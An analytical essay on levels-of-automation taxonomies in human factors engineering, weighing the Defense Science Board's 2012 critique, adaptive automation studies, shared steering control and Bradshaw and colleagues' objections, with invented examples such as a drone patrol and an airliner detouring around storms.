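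In its chapter on acquisition, however, the Board explains the extra staff differently. For the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the military put prototypes into service before it had finished testing them, and troops used them in ways nobody had planned. Their developers had designed them for remote control and given little thought to which decisions a computer could take over. On this explanation, the aircraft needed so many people partly because engineers had automated too little, and a roadmap that pushed for higher levels might even have helped. The numbers show that poor design is expensive without showing that levels caused it.

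The link to lost trust has the least support. Section 3.2 contains no survey of operators and no incident in which a missing display made them distrust a machine. The Board also reports that units often first used these systems in combat because they had little opportunity to practise before deployment, which alone could explain a good deal of distrust.

The claim that using the levels as a roadmap leads to brittle designs is therefore best taken as the judgement of twelve experienced people who had heard the services' plans. It is plausible, but the evidence they published isn't enough to confirm it.

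### The framework that was to replace levels

The Board calls its replacement for the levels a candidate and a starting point. A designer examines a proposed system from three points of view, beginning with the "cognitive echelons", or ranks of people who use it. Pilots and sensor operators control the vehicle and its instruments. Team leaders plan missions, revise the plans and coordinate several vehicles. Mission commanders assess the wider situation and prepare for contingencies. In a briefing on the same work, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, Murphy and Shields (2012) explain that people, computers or both perform each function at each rank. They add that shifting a function from a person to a computer affects performance, cost and staffing.

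The designer also considers each phase of the mission, from preparation and takeoff through the main task to the return. Most existing automation served the routine middle phase, such as flying between planned waypoints. The task force saw neglected opportunities at the start and end of a mission and whenever a plan had to change.

The remaining point of view concerns trade-offs. More autonomy increases what a system can do, but the Board compares this increase to a balloon that can pop if any of five trade-offs is neglected.

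| Name | Trade-off | What autonomy can add | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Optimality against resilience | More precise results in well-understood situations | The system becomes brittle |
| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | Economical use of computing | The system stays locked into a plan that no longer fits |
| Impact | Centralized against distributed control | Action at the appropriate rank | Coordination becomes expensive |
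| Perspectives | Local against global views | A balance between the area covered and the detail seen | Data overload slows decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | Trust, because risk management suits the goals and context | Collaboration breaks down |

One list in the original swaps the definitions of "impact" and "perspectives", but the table and the longer discussion agree with each other.

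Optimality and resilience conflict because an algorithm can be optimal only for situations its designers have modelled. The Board adds that commanders are tempted to work close to the limits of a new capability, which leaves less room for surprises. Its example is the growth from 20 orbits to 85. This pattern resembles the law of stretched systems.

The framework keeps function allocation. Its first requirement is that designers explicitly allocate cognitive functions and responsibilities between the human and the computer. David Woods, who with Dekker had told developers in 2002 to stop asking "who does what", was on the task force that recommended this. His earlier concern appears elsewhere in the report, where the Board warns against the "Substitution Myth" in its discussion of reducing staff.

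### A patrol over a road

Suppose an unmanned aircraft watches for people planting bombs on the road ahead of a convoy. Such aircraft did this work in Iraq and Afghanistan, but these details are invented. Before the flight, the mission commander sets limits on what the aircraft may do without approval, and the team leader approves a route that a computer proposed. The aircraft takes off by itself while the pilot stands ready to abort. Over the road, the autopilot follows the route and the sensor operator searches the video.

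Then a man starts digging at the roadside. The sensor operator tracks him, software plans a new flight path that will keep him in view, and the team leader approves it. The commander decides whether to halt the convoy. After the patrol, the aircraft lands itself and a program sorts the footage for the analysts.

When the digging starts, the steering is at about level 7 on the 1978 scale, because the autopilot acts and then reports what it did. The new route is at level 5, because the computer needs approval, and the decision about the convoy is at level 1 at most. Calling this "a level 7 aircraft" would describe only the steering.

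The trade-offs raise questions that none of these numbers would. One trade-off is between optimality and resilience. Suppose the aircraft can spend ten hours over the road. A program that maximizes coverage will schedule all ten. If the planner instead keeps two hours in reserve, the convoy loses a fifth of its coverage on a quiet day, but the crew can follow a suspect who rides off just as the patrol is due to end.

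If the man rides off earlier, short-term and long-term goals conflict. The Board recounts that crews followed bomb planters from the scene to find the network behind them, which it considered more valuable than finding single devices. But an aircraft that follows a suspect is no longer watching the road. Designers and commanders need to settle in advance who may make that choice, and whether the software can recognize that its plan to cover the road no longer applies.

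The framework is a better guide to this mission than a single level would be, though it doesn't specify how much fuel to hold back. The Board acknowledges that balancing fitness would require a formal measure of brittleness, and Murphy and Shields call for new ways to quantify the trade-offs, resilience and the overhead of coordination. This gap probably wouldn't have surprised Sheridan, whom EE World Online quotes as expecting the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

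A designer who uses the framework also needs a way to record who does what in each function at each moment. The 1978 levels did that quite well in the patrol.

### A description and a plan

A development plan needs outcomes that somebody wants, in an order that makes sense to build them. The ten levels weren't made for this. They describe automation, as the Beaufort scale describes wind. An engineer could move an aircraft from level 7 to level 8 by having the computer report its actions only on request, which would leave the operator knowing less without making the aircraft more capable.

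Sheridan rejected the use of his own scale as a plan. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) quotes a 2018 commentary in which he explained that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". In O'Reilly's online edition of his textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he recalls that he and Verplank proposed levels to counter the view that systems were either automated or not. He mentions the criticism that the levels give no guidance on system design, and answers that the 1978 paper was never meant to give any.

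Sheridan's answer is convincing for the 1978 scale but less so for the 2000 model, which he and his co-authors offered as a guide to what to automate. That model is still not a roadmap, because it helps a designer compare options for one system and does not rank future systems as steps towards full automation. But it is more than a description, and Sheridan's statement should not be applied to everything that he and others later did with levels.

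Kaber, who co-developed the other set of ten levels, also recommends levels for comparing options. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, notes that taxonomies of levels "are not prescriptive". He nevertheless advises designers to begin with one when a system is still a concept, to identify feasible allocations and project their outcomes. For detailed design, he suggests using other methods alongside a fuller taxonomy that describes how people respond to each level. He leaves levels out only when designers test prototypes, where he relies entirely on the other methods, several of which come from critics of levels. The Board's argument hardly applies to this use of levels to compare designs.

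SAE International, a standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. Canellas and Haga quote its caveat that the levels are "not a specification". The US road safety regulator adopted them as its standard categories anyway. Sheridan's 2018 commentary gives those categories as an example of levels that do not suit their context.

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises and must take over at once when necessary. Canellas and Haga call this "leftover allocation", in which engineers automate whatever they can and assume that a person will manage the rest. They count five fatal Tesla crashes at Level 2 and describe them as symptoms of a failed system of levels. Their evidence is largely research on how poorly people monitor machines. It is a good reason to distrust the arrangement but, like the Board's evidence, it does not show that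 levels led to it. A manufacturer that had never heard of levels could also have automated steering and speed and left the driver to watch.

### What the Board refutes

The Board objects to using the taxonomy as a development plan, not to the taxonomy itself. Part of its argument assumes that the taxonomy is sensible, because saying that people misread the scale implies that it has a correct reading. The objection about changing functions is also compatible with levels as Sheridan and Verplank applied them, one decision at a time.

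The Board is harsher in the executive summary, where it concludes that DoD-funded studies of levels are "not particularly helpful" to design and criticises their taxonomies for implying that machines have discrete levels of intelligence. These were the services' own schemes, so the criticism is consistent with the defence of Sheridan in section 3.2. The Board adds that autonomy is a continuum, running from human control of every decision to high-level supervision. If that is true, it counts against treating the levels as natural kinds, but people often divide continuous quantities into useful bands. The claim also fits awkwardly with the Board's better point that a system can be at several levels at once, which a single continuum can't show. Whether levels form one useful scale is a separate question.

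These arguments do not prove enough about the levels themselves to justify telling a department to abandon them, but the recommendation is more reasonable as practical advice. If several groups keep turning a vocabulary into milestones and then have to reconcile their versions of it, dropping the vocabulary may be easier than teaching everyone to read it properly.

A year later, Bradshaw and colleagues cited the Board in support of a broader conclusion, that levels are at fault as well as roadmaps. They argued that levels let people treat different kinds of work as equivalent. The Board does not argue this, and it does not call levels a fixed allocation of functions. It comes closest to doing so when it objects that taxonomies imply that a class of vehicles can operate at one level for an entire mission. The two texts are not independent, since Woods served on the task force and co-wrote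 the article.

### Levels in defence documents after 2012

The Board itself continued to refer to levels of autonomy. A recommendation in its chapter on testing begins "As the level of autonomy increases", some forty pages after the section in which the Board calls such levels useless.

In November 2012, four months after the report, the DoD issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive grades weapons by what is left to the operator, though it does not number the grades. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and a human-supervised version lets an operator intervene and stop it. The department kept these categories when it revised the directive in 2023. It uses them to decide which weapons need senior officials' approval before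 development and fielding, so a programme gains nothing by moving from one category to the next.

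## The reply that levels can change during operation

Mica Endsley and David Kaber, who devised the second set of ten levels, reply to the charge that levels fix the division of labour in advance. They argue that a taxonomy lists options, and that a system can use different levels for different functions and change levels as it works. A designer therefore doesn't have to choose one level for a whole aircraft or a whole flight.

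Endsley defended levels in a 2018 commentary, *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. In Kaber's summary, she holds that levels are useful but that designers need a broader model in which the level is one of several variables. Her slides from April 2018, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, include a grid with functions such as guidance and targeting on one axis, and levels from fully manual to full autonomy on the other. The designer has to decide what to automate, how much, and when. Endsley notes beside the grid that the level for a given task "can shift over time as needs dictate".

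### A level for each function at each moment

A fixed scheme assigns each function f, such as steering, one level, L(f). A dynamic scheme assigns it a level L(f, t), which can change with the time t during operation.

The airliner approaching a line of storms could move between levels of the 2000 version of the scale during its flight. In clear air, the computer proposes changes of route and flies them if the captain approves. When a storm is close, the computer flies a detour unless the captain cancels it in time. Later the captain switches off the autopilot and flies by hand, while the computer goes on suggesting routes.

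| Function | 14:00, clear air | 14:20, storm close ahead | 14:25, captain flying by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the route | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Steering | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The charge of constancy implies that L(f, t) does not vary with t, and the charge that levels describe whole systems implies that it does not vary with f. On this flight it varies with both, although every number in the table comes from an ordinary scale of levels.

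Some dynamic schemes are familiar. Taylor, who criticized designers for setting static levels, gives the example of the autopilot, whose level a pilot can adjust at any time.

### What makes the level change

The notation records changes but doesn't explain them. *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback to Drive Adaptive Task Sharing* describes the usual mechanism as a loop. The system measures the operator's workload in real time, decision logic uses the measurement to determine whether to turn help on or off, and the automation or the display changes accordingly. The machine makes this decision in adaptive automation, and the operator makes it in adaptable automation.

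The level of automation can go up or down during operation. According to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, researchers introduced adaptive automation because people who only watched for failures soon performed badly. The remedy was to lower the level from time to time by giving them small manual tasks.

*Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) lists several triggers that researchers have proposed. The table adds schedules and operator requests, and gives the main difficulty of each.

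| Trigger | What starts the change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | Something happens that threatens the system's goals, such as a malfunction | The designer must have foreseen the event |
| Measured performance | The operator's score falls below a set value | The operator is already struggling when help arrives |
| Physiological signal | Brain activity or heart rate suggests a high or low workload | The signal may have another cause |
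| Model of behaviour | A model predicts which division of labour will produce the desired performance | The model may be wrong about this operator |
| Schedule | A set time arrives | The operator may not need the change |
| Operator request | The operator presses a button or gives a command | The operator must notice the need and find time to ask |

Designers have built systems that use even the more ambitious triggers. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, for example, describes an air traffic controller's interface connected to a workload index computed from electrical activity in the brain.

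A good measurement still does not settle whether the level should change. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* points out that showing a signal identifies a mental state does not show that the state predicts harm, or that the risk justifies stepping in. A controller's readings might change because she is overloaded or because she is concentrating well on a hard problem. Taking a task away would help only if she were overloaded.

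Partly for this reason, some designers leave the decision with people. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), by Endsley, airmen would choose when to invoke autonomy, and the system would take over by itself only in limited cases, such as when time is very short or people are about to die. The adaptive task-sharing study goes further. Its display shows two pilots that their workloads are unbalanced and recommends a different split, but the pilots decide whether to follow it. Clamann's *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (2003) treats the authority to invoke automation as a design decision separate from which functions to automate, and divides that authority into levels.

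### What a handover costs

Each change of level makes extra work for the operator, whoever decides on it. When a task comes back from the machine, the operator has to notice, work out what the machine is still doing, and take in the state of the task before acting. Endsley warns in her slides that people who have been out of the loop are slow at each of these steps. Researchers have studied the problem extensively in driving. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, cite one review that found 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from an automated car, and another that covered 189 studies of takeover warnings.

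A person can also misread which mode the machine is in. De Winter and his co-authors describe mode errors, in which someone does what would be right in one mode while the device is in another. These errors are more likely when a system has many modes and can change them automatically. A dynamic scheme with ten levels and an automatic trigger has both features, so some of the flexibility offered in reply to the critics also increases the risk of mode errors.

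Kaber and colleagues compare adaptive automation to unreliable automation, because in both the help comes and goes, sometimes without notice. They cite a 1990 experiment by Crocoll and Coury in which people who received information from unreliable automation did better than people who received recommended decisions from it. How much performance suffers when help is lost may therefore depend on which function people have to take over.

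Automation that switches on only briefly can increase an operator's workload. Suppose, for illustration, that automation saves an operator 20 seconds of attention in every minute, and that each change of level takes 15 seconds of reorientation. An automated period begins and ends with a change, so it must last longer than 90 seconds to save more than the 30 seconds those changes take. If the automation switched on for only one minute at a time, the operator would be busier than with no automation. Adaptable automation makes the changes less surprising, but the operator has to decide when to change levels and request it, often at the busiest moment.

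### Changing the level on a schedule

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) combined intermediate levels of automation with adaptive automation, which researchers had previously studied separately. Participants worked on a dynamic control task and a secondary monitoring task at the same time. The control task alternated between manual operation and automation at a low, intermediate or high level, with the automation running for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the task time. Kaber and Endsley compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control, and measured situation awareness, workload and performance on both tasks.

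The article probably reports the same experiment as Kaber's (1997) dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, which has a matching design and gives more detail. Kaber tested thirty people, whose secondary task was to watch a gauge. He used five levels from Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy: batch processing (level 3), shared control (4), blended decision making (6), supervisory control (9) and full automation (10).

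The level of automation mainly affected situation awareness and performance on the control task. Low-level automation produced the best performance, while intermediate levels produced higher situation awareness without improving performance or reducing workload. The share of time under automation mainly affected how hard people found the control task and how well they did on the secondary task. People had more attention to spare for monitoring when the computer worked for longer.

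Batch processing was the best level for performance overall, and the longest automation time was the best schedule, but batch processing did not do best under that schedule. A designer who chose the level from one experiment and the schedule from another could easily have picked a poor combination.

The experiment supports treating level and time as separate variables, as L(f, t) does. It gives less support to the hope that moving between levels will keep operators aware of what is happening, since the dissertation found that the schedule had little effect on situation awareness compared with the level. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites the 2004 article, among several studies, as evidence that adaptive automation improves performance, workload, situation awareness and skill retention. The other studies may show this, but in Kaber and Endsley's experiment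 the gain in awareness came from the intermediate levels.

The design also limits what the experiment can show about the reply. The computer switched at set times whether or not anyone needed help, so a designer cannot learn from the results how to choose when to switch. As Kaber and colleagues later pointed out, planning and decision-making passed between person and computer together with monitoring and implementation, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of handing over decisions.

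### Changing one function at a time

Kaber and colleagues designed their 2002 study for NASA to remove that difficulty. They automated one of the four stages of information processing in each group and left the rest of the work unchanged. A journal article the team published in 2005 probably reports the same experiment.

Forty university students who were new to the task watched a simulated radar screen on which aircraft approached an airport at the centre. They had to clear each aircraft before it reached the airport or collided with another. Clearing an aircraft took one mouse click to establish contact, another to issue the clearance, and at least 30 seconds of processing. Most of the screen was hidden, so participants had to move a small window across it to find the aircraft. Meanwhile, they watched a gauge on a second screen and corrected its pointer whenever it left the green zone.

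Each of four groups of eight received help with a different stage, and a fifth group worked entirely by hand.

| Stage | What the computer did when help was on |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Moved the window across the screen and could lock it on to an aircraft |
| Analysing information | Listed every aircraft with its speed, direction, distance and risk of collision |
| Deciding | Ranked the aircraft in the order in which to clear them |
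| Carrying out the action | Issued the clearance automatically after the first click |

The gauge determined when help came on and went off. The experimenters calculated an average score and a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary, from each person's practice session. Help came on if the score fell more than one standard deviation below that average and went off if it rose more than one above. For example, with a hypothetical average of 0.70 and standard deviation of 0.10, help would come on below 0.60 and go off above 0.80. Nothing changed between the two thresholds, which kept the system from switching back and forth at every small fluctuation. A computer beeped in the experimenter's earpiece when a change was due, and the experimenter pressed a key to make it, without warning to the participant.

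The clearest benefit came from helping people carry out actions. In the second of two 20-minute trials, people who had this help cleared a larger share of aircraft while it was off than people who never had any help. They also seemed to do better than the other groups while help was on, but that difference was only marginally significant. On the gauge, people did better while the computer was acquiring information or carrying out actions than while it was analysing information. Overall workload ratings did not differ between the adaptive groups and the manual group.

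Kaber and colleagues conclude that people adapt better to changes in the automation of sensing and acting than to changes in the automation of analysis and decisions. The comparison is not quite fair, because the groups with help in analysis or decisions faced six aircraft at a time, one more than the other two adaptive groups. The researchers chose these numbers to equalize the workload, but relied on ratings from only four people in a pilot test. The extra aircraft could account for some of the difference between the groups.

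For information analysis, the trigger failed. The list of aircraft held people's attention, and they monitored the gauge less well with the list than without it. Once the list appeared, they were unlikely to reach the score that would have removed it. Kaber and colleagues acknowledge that they based their criterion on the assumption that automation would relieve the operator. The rule meant to make the automation flexible therefore contained a small version of the substitution myth.

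The study also had no group with constant help at a single stage, so it can show that intermittent help was better than none, but not that a changing level was better than a fixed one. An earlier experiment by Hilburn and colleagues, which Kaber and colleagues describe, addresses this more directly. Experienced air traffic controllers worked with a program that planned descents and gave advice on conflicts. The program was on all the time, never, or only in heavy traffic, and the controllers' mental workload rose least when it was on only in heavy traffic.

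In *Adaptive Automation*, a wider review prepared for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. A smaller body of research suggested that it helped people recognize failures and recover from them. The review found few detailed guidelines for designing such systems. It also noted that adaptive systems work better when they interact with operators by rules of etiquette like those of human crews. There is therefore reasonable evidence that changing the level during operation can work better than keeping it fixed, if the changes are well designed.

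### How much the reply answers

The reply refutes the charge that the scales require a constant level of automation, but the charge can still apply to how designers use them. A designer who chooses a static level gets no benefit from a scale that allows the level to change.

Assigning levels to separate functions also means that a level need not describe a whole system. The Defense Science Board's remark about functions that change during a mission describes nearly the same thing as L(f, t), a level that depends on the function and the time, so a defender of dynamic levels can accept it entirely.

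Neelam Naikar made a subtler objection about time in the same special issue as Endsley's commentary. As Kaber's slides summarize it, levels describe who does what but not who *can* do it. On the storm flight, L(steering, 14:20) is 7, but the captain could have been flying by hand instead, and the crew's ability to cope with a failure depends on such alternatives. A designer could answer Naikar by listing all the levels available for each function at each moment. The scale supplies the labels for this list, but to fill it in, the designer has to study what the people and machines can do. Naikar proposed diagrams for that purpose.

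### Functions that depend on one another

Bradshaw and colleagues had already considered dynamic allocation in 2013, five years before Endsley's commentary. Jeffrey Bradshaw had worked on the idea himself and had written about "adjustable autonomy" in 2004. He and his colleagues recount that researchers turned to dynamic allocation because a person or machine that suits a task at one time may not suit it at another. Some tasks required a person and others a machine, but for tasks that both could do, researchers proposed software that would assign the work to whichever was available.

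Bradshaw and colleagues object that people and machines share many functions in complex systems, so designers have to consider how their efforts combine and where their goals conflict. Automating a subtask also changes how the parts of the task rely on one another, introducing what they call "novel elements of interdependence within the work system".

When the captain takes over the steering in the storm flight, the level for choosing the route also has to change from 6, because the computer can no longer fly the detour itself. The captain's work on choosing the route changes too, since flying by hand through rough air leaves less attention for comparing detours.

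Let W(g, t) be the work that function g requires of the person at time t. If substitution held, W(g, t) would depend only on L(g, t), the level of that function at that moment. Bradshaw and colleagues' objection implies that it also depends on the levels of other functions. It can depend on past levels too, because people lose track of tasks they have not been doing and eventually lose skill at them. A table of L(f, t) is therefore useful for working out W(g, t) but not sufficient, and a designer who changes the levels during operation can still misjudge the operator's work.

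In the NASA experiment, when the computer took over part of the analysis, the person got worse at a separate task, watching the gauge. The experimenters had specified the level of each function and the rule for changing it, but those specifications did not indicate that this would happen.

People who work on dynamic automation don't necessarily overlook such effects. The 2019 paper *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* warns developers against the substitution myth. Endsley says in her slides that a system and its operators need a shared understanding of how the system's status affects the operators' tasks, and vice versa. She sensibly places this requirement in her broader model, next to the level of automation, which means that the levels do not meet the objection by themselves.

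Designers can accept this objection and still use handovers. When they change the level of a function, they can use Johnson and colleagues' design method to study which other functions the change will affect. Bradshaw and colleagues make the stronger claim that when people and machines work continuously on the same task, "the very idea of task handoffs becomes incongruous". Their example is a group of analysts and software agents trying to understand events on a computer network in near real time. They don't describe a particular exchange between an analyst and an agent, so it is hard to tell whether a careful observer could divide the work into separate handovers.

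### Two pairs of hands on the wheel

Driving is a case in which an observer could not tell which level of automation is in use. A driver and a car can trade control of the steering or share it, as Sheridan and Verplank distinguished in 1978. De Winter and his co-authors focus on haptic shared control, in which a motor applies a guiding force to the steering wheel while the driver holds it. Basic versions are sold as lane-keeping assistance.

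L(f, t) describes traded control well. With adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front, the level for controlling speed rises when the driver switches the system on and falls when the driver takes over again. This is adaptable automation because the driver makes the changes, whereas emergency braking is adaptive because the car can apply the brakes without a request. A driver may also share control of the steering with the car while trading control of the speed, which the notation can represent because steering and speed are separate functions.

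The reply has trouble with shared steering. The 1978 scale describes who selects an action, who approves it and who starts it, but these questions have no separate answers when the human and the computer both apply force to one wheel. Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy is more promising, because it allows the human and the computer to perform a function jointly. In haptic steering, both watch the road, work out possible paths, choose one and turn the wheel. But none of the taxonomy's ten levels has them share all four functions. Level 4 leaves selecting to the human, and level 6 leaves implementing to the computer.

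Someone could add an eleventh level for this arrangement, but it would not show whether the motor is helping or opposing the driver, which matters most to the driver. Suppose the driver pulls the wheel to the left with a torque, or turning force, of 3 newton-metres and the motor adds 1 in the same direction. The total is 4. If the driver instead pulls to the left with 5 and the motor pulls to the right with 1, the total is again 4 and the car turns in the same way. But the motor is now opposing the driver, perhaps because the driver has seen a pothole that the car has not detected. Both cases would have the same level, and neither involves a handover of control.

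Bradshaw and colleagues are right that some functions do not pass between person and machine in a way that L(f, t) can represent, but they may overestimate how many. De Winter and colleagues complain that even human factors experts use "shared control" for almost any arrangement in which imperfect automation needs a person. Many of these arrangements are traded control, in which a machine does the task and a person monitors it. Warnings and decision aids also fall outside De Winter and colleagues' definition of shared control, because the person still makes the decision and carries it out. Bradshaw and colleagues do not say how many of their shared functions would meet this stricter definition.

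It is also unclear whether sharing control is better. Its advocates say that it keeps drivers involved, so that they can catch the automation's errors when it reaches its limits. De Winter and Dodou argued in 2011 that it improved driving only slightly over manual control. In the 2022 article, which grew out of ten years of classroom debates, one co-author defends haptic shared control and another defends traded control. They agree that trading works better in simple surroundings and sharing in moderately complex ones, but they had found only two studies that compared the two directly. If they are right, a changing level describes a car well on a quiet motorway, where it can steer alone for long stretches, but poorly on busier roads, where the driver and the car do better steering together.

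## The objection that levels do not form a single useful scale

A scheme that gives each function its own level at each moment still places every function on one ordered scale. Bradshaw and colleagues deny that autonomy has such a scale. They give seven brief reasons for dropping levels, several of which depend on their earlier claim that the word "autonomy" covers two properties that can vary separately.

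### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

One of these properties is self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help. French speakers use *autonome* in this sense for a person who can live independently. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region. A machine may be able to do a job alone but not be allowed to, or be allowed to act freely in a job that it does badly.

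The early Mars rovers were capable of more than NASA let them do on their own. A sizeable team of engineers directed them in detail because NASA feared the consequences of a failure and didn't fully trust the rovers' software. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They use "over-trust" for a machine with more freedom than its abilities justify. A machine with little ability or freedom burdens its operators, and one with a great deal of both can still cause trouble if people can't tell what it is doing.

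A household thermostat has plenty of self-sufficiency and freedom for the narrow task of keeping a room warm. It needs no help, and it turns on the heating without anyone's approval. If it drifts out of calibration, it loses self-sufficiency but keeps its freedom, and its owner trusts it too much until the room gets cold.

| Machine | Self-sufficiency | Self-directedness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
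| Thermostat in good order | High for its task | High for its task | Balance |
| Thermostat out of calibration | Low | High | Over-trust |
| Early Mars rover | High | Low | Under-reliance |

The label "under-reliance" suggests that NASA was too cautious, which the example does not show. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supervised rover does one unit of science a day for 100 days. Unsupervised, it would do 1.5 units a day but have a 1 per cent chance each day of getting stuck for good. Its expected total is 1.5 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 94 units, against 100 under supervision. So engineers can have good reason to restrict a machine that succeeds on 99 days out of 100. Whether or not NASA was right, one number could not have recorded both what the rover was able to do and how much it was allowed to do on its own.

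A defender of the 1978 scale can accept this. Sheridan and Verplank's levels mostly concern who selects an action and who approves it, which are matters of self-directedness. Parasuraman and colleagues have the designer consider reliability in a separate step, and reliability covers much of self-sufficiency. On this reading, each property has its own measure, and people make a mistake when they use the level for both, as when they assume that a higher level means a more capable machine.

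### What the scale leaves out

Three of the seven reasons concern omissions. One is the complaint that levels lump different kinds of work together and so encourage the substitution myth. The four-stage model partly addresses this by giving deciding and acting separate levels, but it has no stage for coordination, such as telling air traffic control about a detour.

Bradshaw and colleagues also say that levels cannot meet current and future challenges, by which they mainly mean teamwork between people and machines. The criticism is fair, but it shows only that designers need something besides levels.

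Canellas and Haga argue less convincingly that levels are not "human-centered". If they were, Canellas and Haga write, engineers would not have to state separately that technology must be usable, useful, understandable and observable. But no classification contains every requirement for a good design, and Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy at least shows the human's share of each function. The complaint fits the driving levels better because, as Canellas and Haga point out, their names ("partial driving automation", "high driving automation") describe only what the machine does.

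### Whether the levels are in order

A scale of levels should show which of two arrangements is more automated. Bradshaw and colleagues object that this is often unclear, and that a machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness in the same situation.

The 1978 scale has an ordering problem even if one ignores self-sufficiency, because it combines two separate variables. From level 5 to level 7, the computer needs less and less permission. From level 7 to level 9, permission no longer changes, but the computer tells the human less and less. A chemical plant controller that asks before it closes a valve but never reports whether the valve closed would be at level 5 by permission, but its silence afterwards resembles level 9. An operator might well prefer a level 7 controller, which closes the valve without asking and always reports that it has done so.

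Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy allows a more exact test, which scores each of its four functions (monitoring, generating, selecting and implementing) 0 if the human does it, 1 if both do it and 2 if the computer does it. One level is clearly more automated than another if it scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. By this test, level 6 (1, 1, 1, 2) is clearly more automated than level 5 (1, 1, 0, 2). Neither level 6 nor level 7 (1, 2, 0, 2) is clearly more automated than the other, because at level 7 the computer does more of the generating but less of the selecting.

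The ten levels form 45 pairs, and only three fail this test: levels 3 and 4, 6 and 7, and 7 and 8. That is a good result for a kind of scale that critics call inconsistently ordered. However, all three failures are between neighbours, so a third of the nine steps up the scale do not clearly increase automation. The result also depends on the ten combinations that Endsley and Kaber chose. Among all 81 possible combinations, only 37.5 per cent of pairs pass, so a designer who needs one of the other 71 often cannot say which arrangement is more automated.

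The natural response is to keep the four scores separate instead of adding them into one level. Parasuraman and colleagues did something similar when they gave each stage its own scale. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, consider this response, with separate hierarchies for stages or for functions such as the autopilot. They warn that researchers who adopt it may end up describing unique cases one at a time, without the general predictions that made levels attractive to designers. Separate scales describe each system accurately, but the warning has force because an experiment on one of 81 profiles reveals much less about the other 80 than an experiment on a single scale would reveal about its other levels, if a single scale worked.

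Ranking machines correctly by level of automation can still give the wrong impression of who determines the result. One pilot may habitually second-guess and override a system that decides and acts by itself. Another may have to obey an alert at once because procedures or regulations require it, and so do little more than carry out its instruction. The first system has the higher level of automation, yet its pilot has more influence over what happens.

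Part of the answer is to classify the rules along with the machine. At level 4 of the 1978 scale, the human may or may not do what the computer selects, so an alert that the pilot must obey doesn't belong there. It doesn't fit any other level well either, because the computer decides and the human carries out the action. The habitual override is harder to classify because it comes from the pilot's behavior, not the system's design.

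### Dependence on context

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that self-sufficiency is always relative to a situation, and that nobody can automate a function well without understanding the task, its goals and its surroundings. Their example is a thermostat that manages a living room perfectly but would be a poor outdoor sensor in Antarctica. People's self-sufficiency is relative too. Even a Navy SEAL, who looks highly autonomous, relies on his team for work he can't do alone, and the team relies on the wider mission.

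The remedy is to state the conditions together with the level. Engineers of automated cars do this with the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they designed a feature. Stating the conditions makes each description more accurate but makes vehicles harder to compare. The industry has used "Level 4" both for minivans that Waymo, a maker of self-driving systems, ran on public roads in Arizona and for slow shuttles on dedicated tracks at Heathrow Airport. Neither vehicle can go everywhere the other can, so they can't be ranked by where they operate, and the shared label does little to help a city choose between them.

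Levels are more informative where the context hardly varies. Passenger railways have four grades of automation, and London's Victoria line has run automatically since 1968. Trains on such a line have the track to themselves and meet similar conditions every day, so a planner can learn a lot from the grade alone. The objection about context is therefore strongest against levels for machines that work in open surroundings, among people who don't know what the machines can do.

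### Activities that happen at once

Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that levels encourage "reductive thinking", the habit of treating something complex as simpler than it is. In particular, people come to see an activity as a sequence when its parts happen at the same time. The 1978 table encourages this by setting out each decision as a series of steps.

A designer can represent simultaneous work by giving each function its own level. When a pilot flies by hand with the autothrottle on, for example, control of pitch (the angle of the nose) is at level 1 and control of the engines is at about level 7. But pitch and speed affect each other, so when the autothrottle changes the speed, the pilot has to correct the pitch. The two levels are accurate, but they don't show this extra work.

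Steps can lose information even for a single function, because they divide an interaction that varies continuously. For example, in levels 5 to 7 of the 2000 version, let *w* be the time the computer waits for a veto before it acts.

- If *w* is zero, the computer acts and then informs the human, which is level 7.
- If *w* is infinite, the computer never acts without approval, which is level 5.
- Every value in between is level 6.

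A captain with thirty seconds to cancel a detour and a captain with one second are both at level 6, although one second is too short to judge a detour and so amounts to level 7 in practice. The designer can show the difference by stating *w*, the time allowed to cancel. But anyone who knows *w* can work out which of the three levels applies, so the level is then only a name for a range of values of *w*.

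A level's name can still help a regulator, who must draw a line between systems that need special approval and those that don't. Most people can understand a line such as "the computer may act without approval." The cockpit designer instead needs *w* and an estimate of how long a captain takes to assess a detour.

### What a designer can learn from a level

The last of the seven reasons is that levels give designers too little guidance. Bradshaw and colleagues claim that levels provide "no assistance" in getting from a study of how people work to software that engineers can build.

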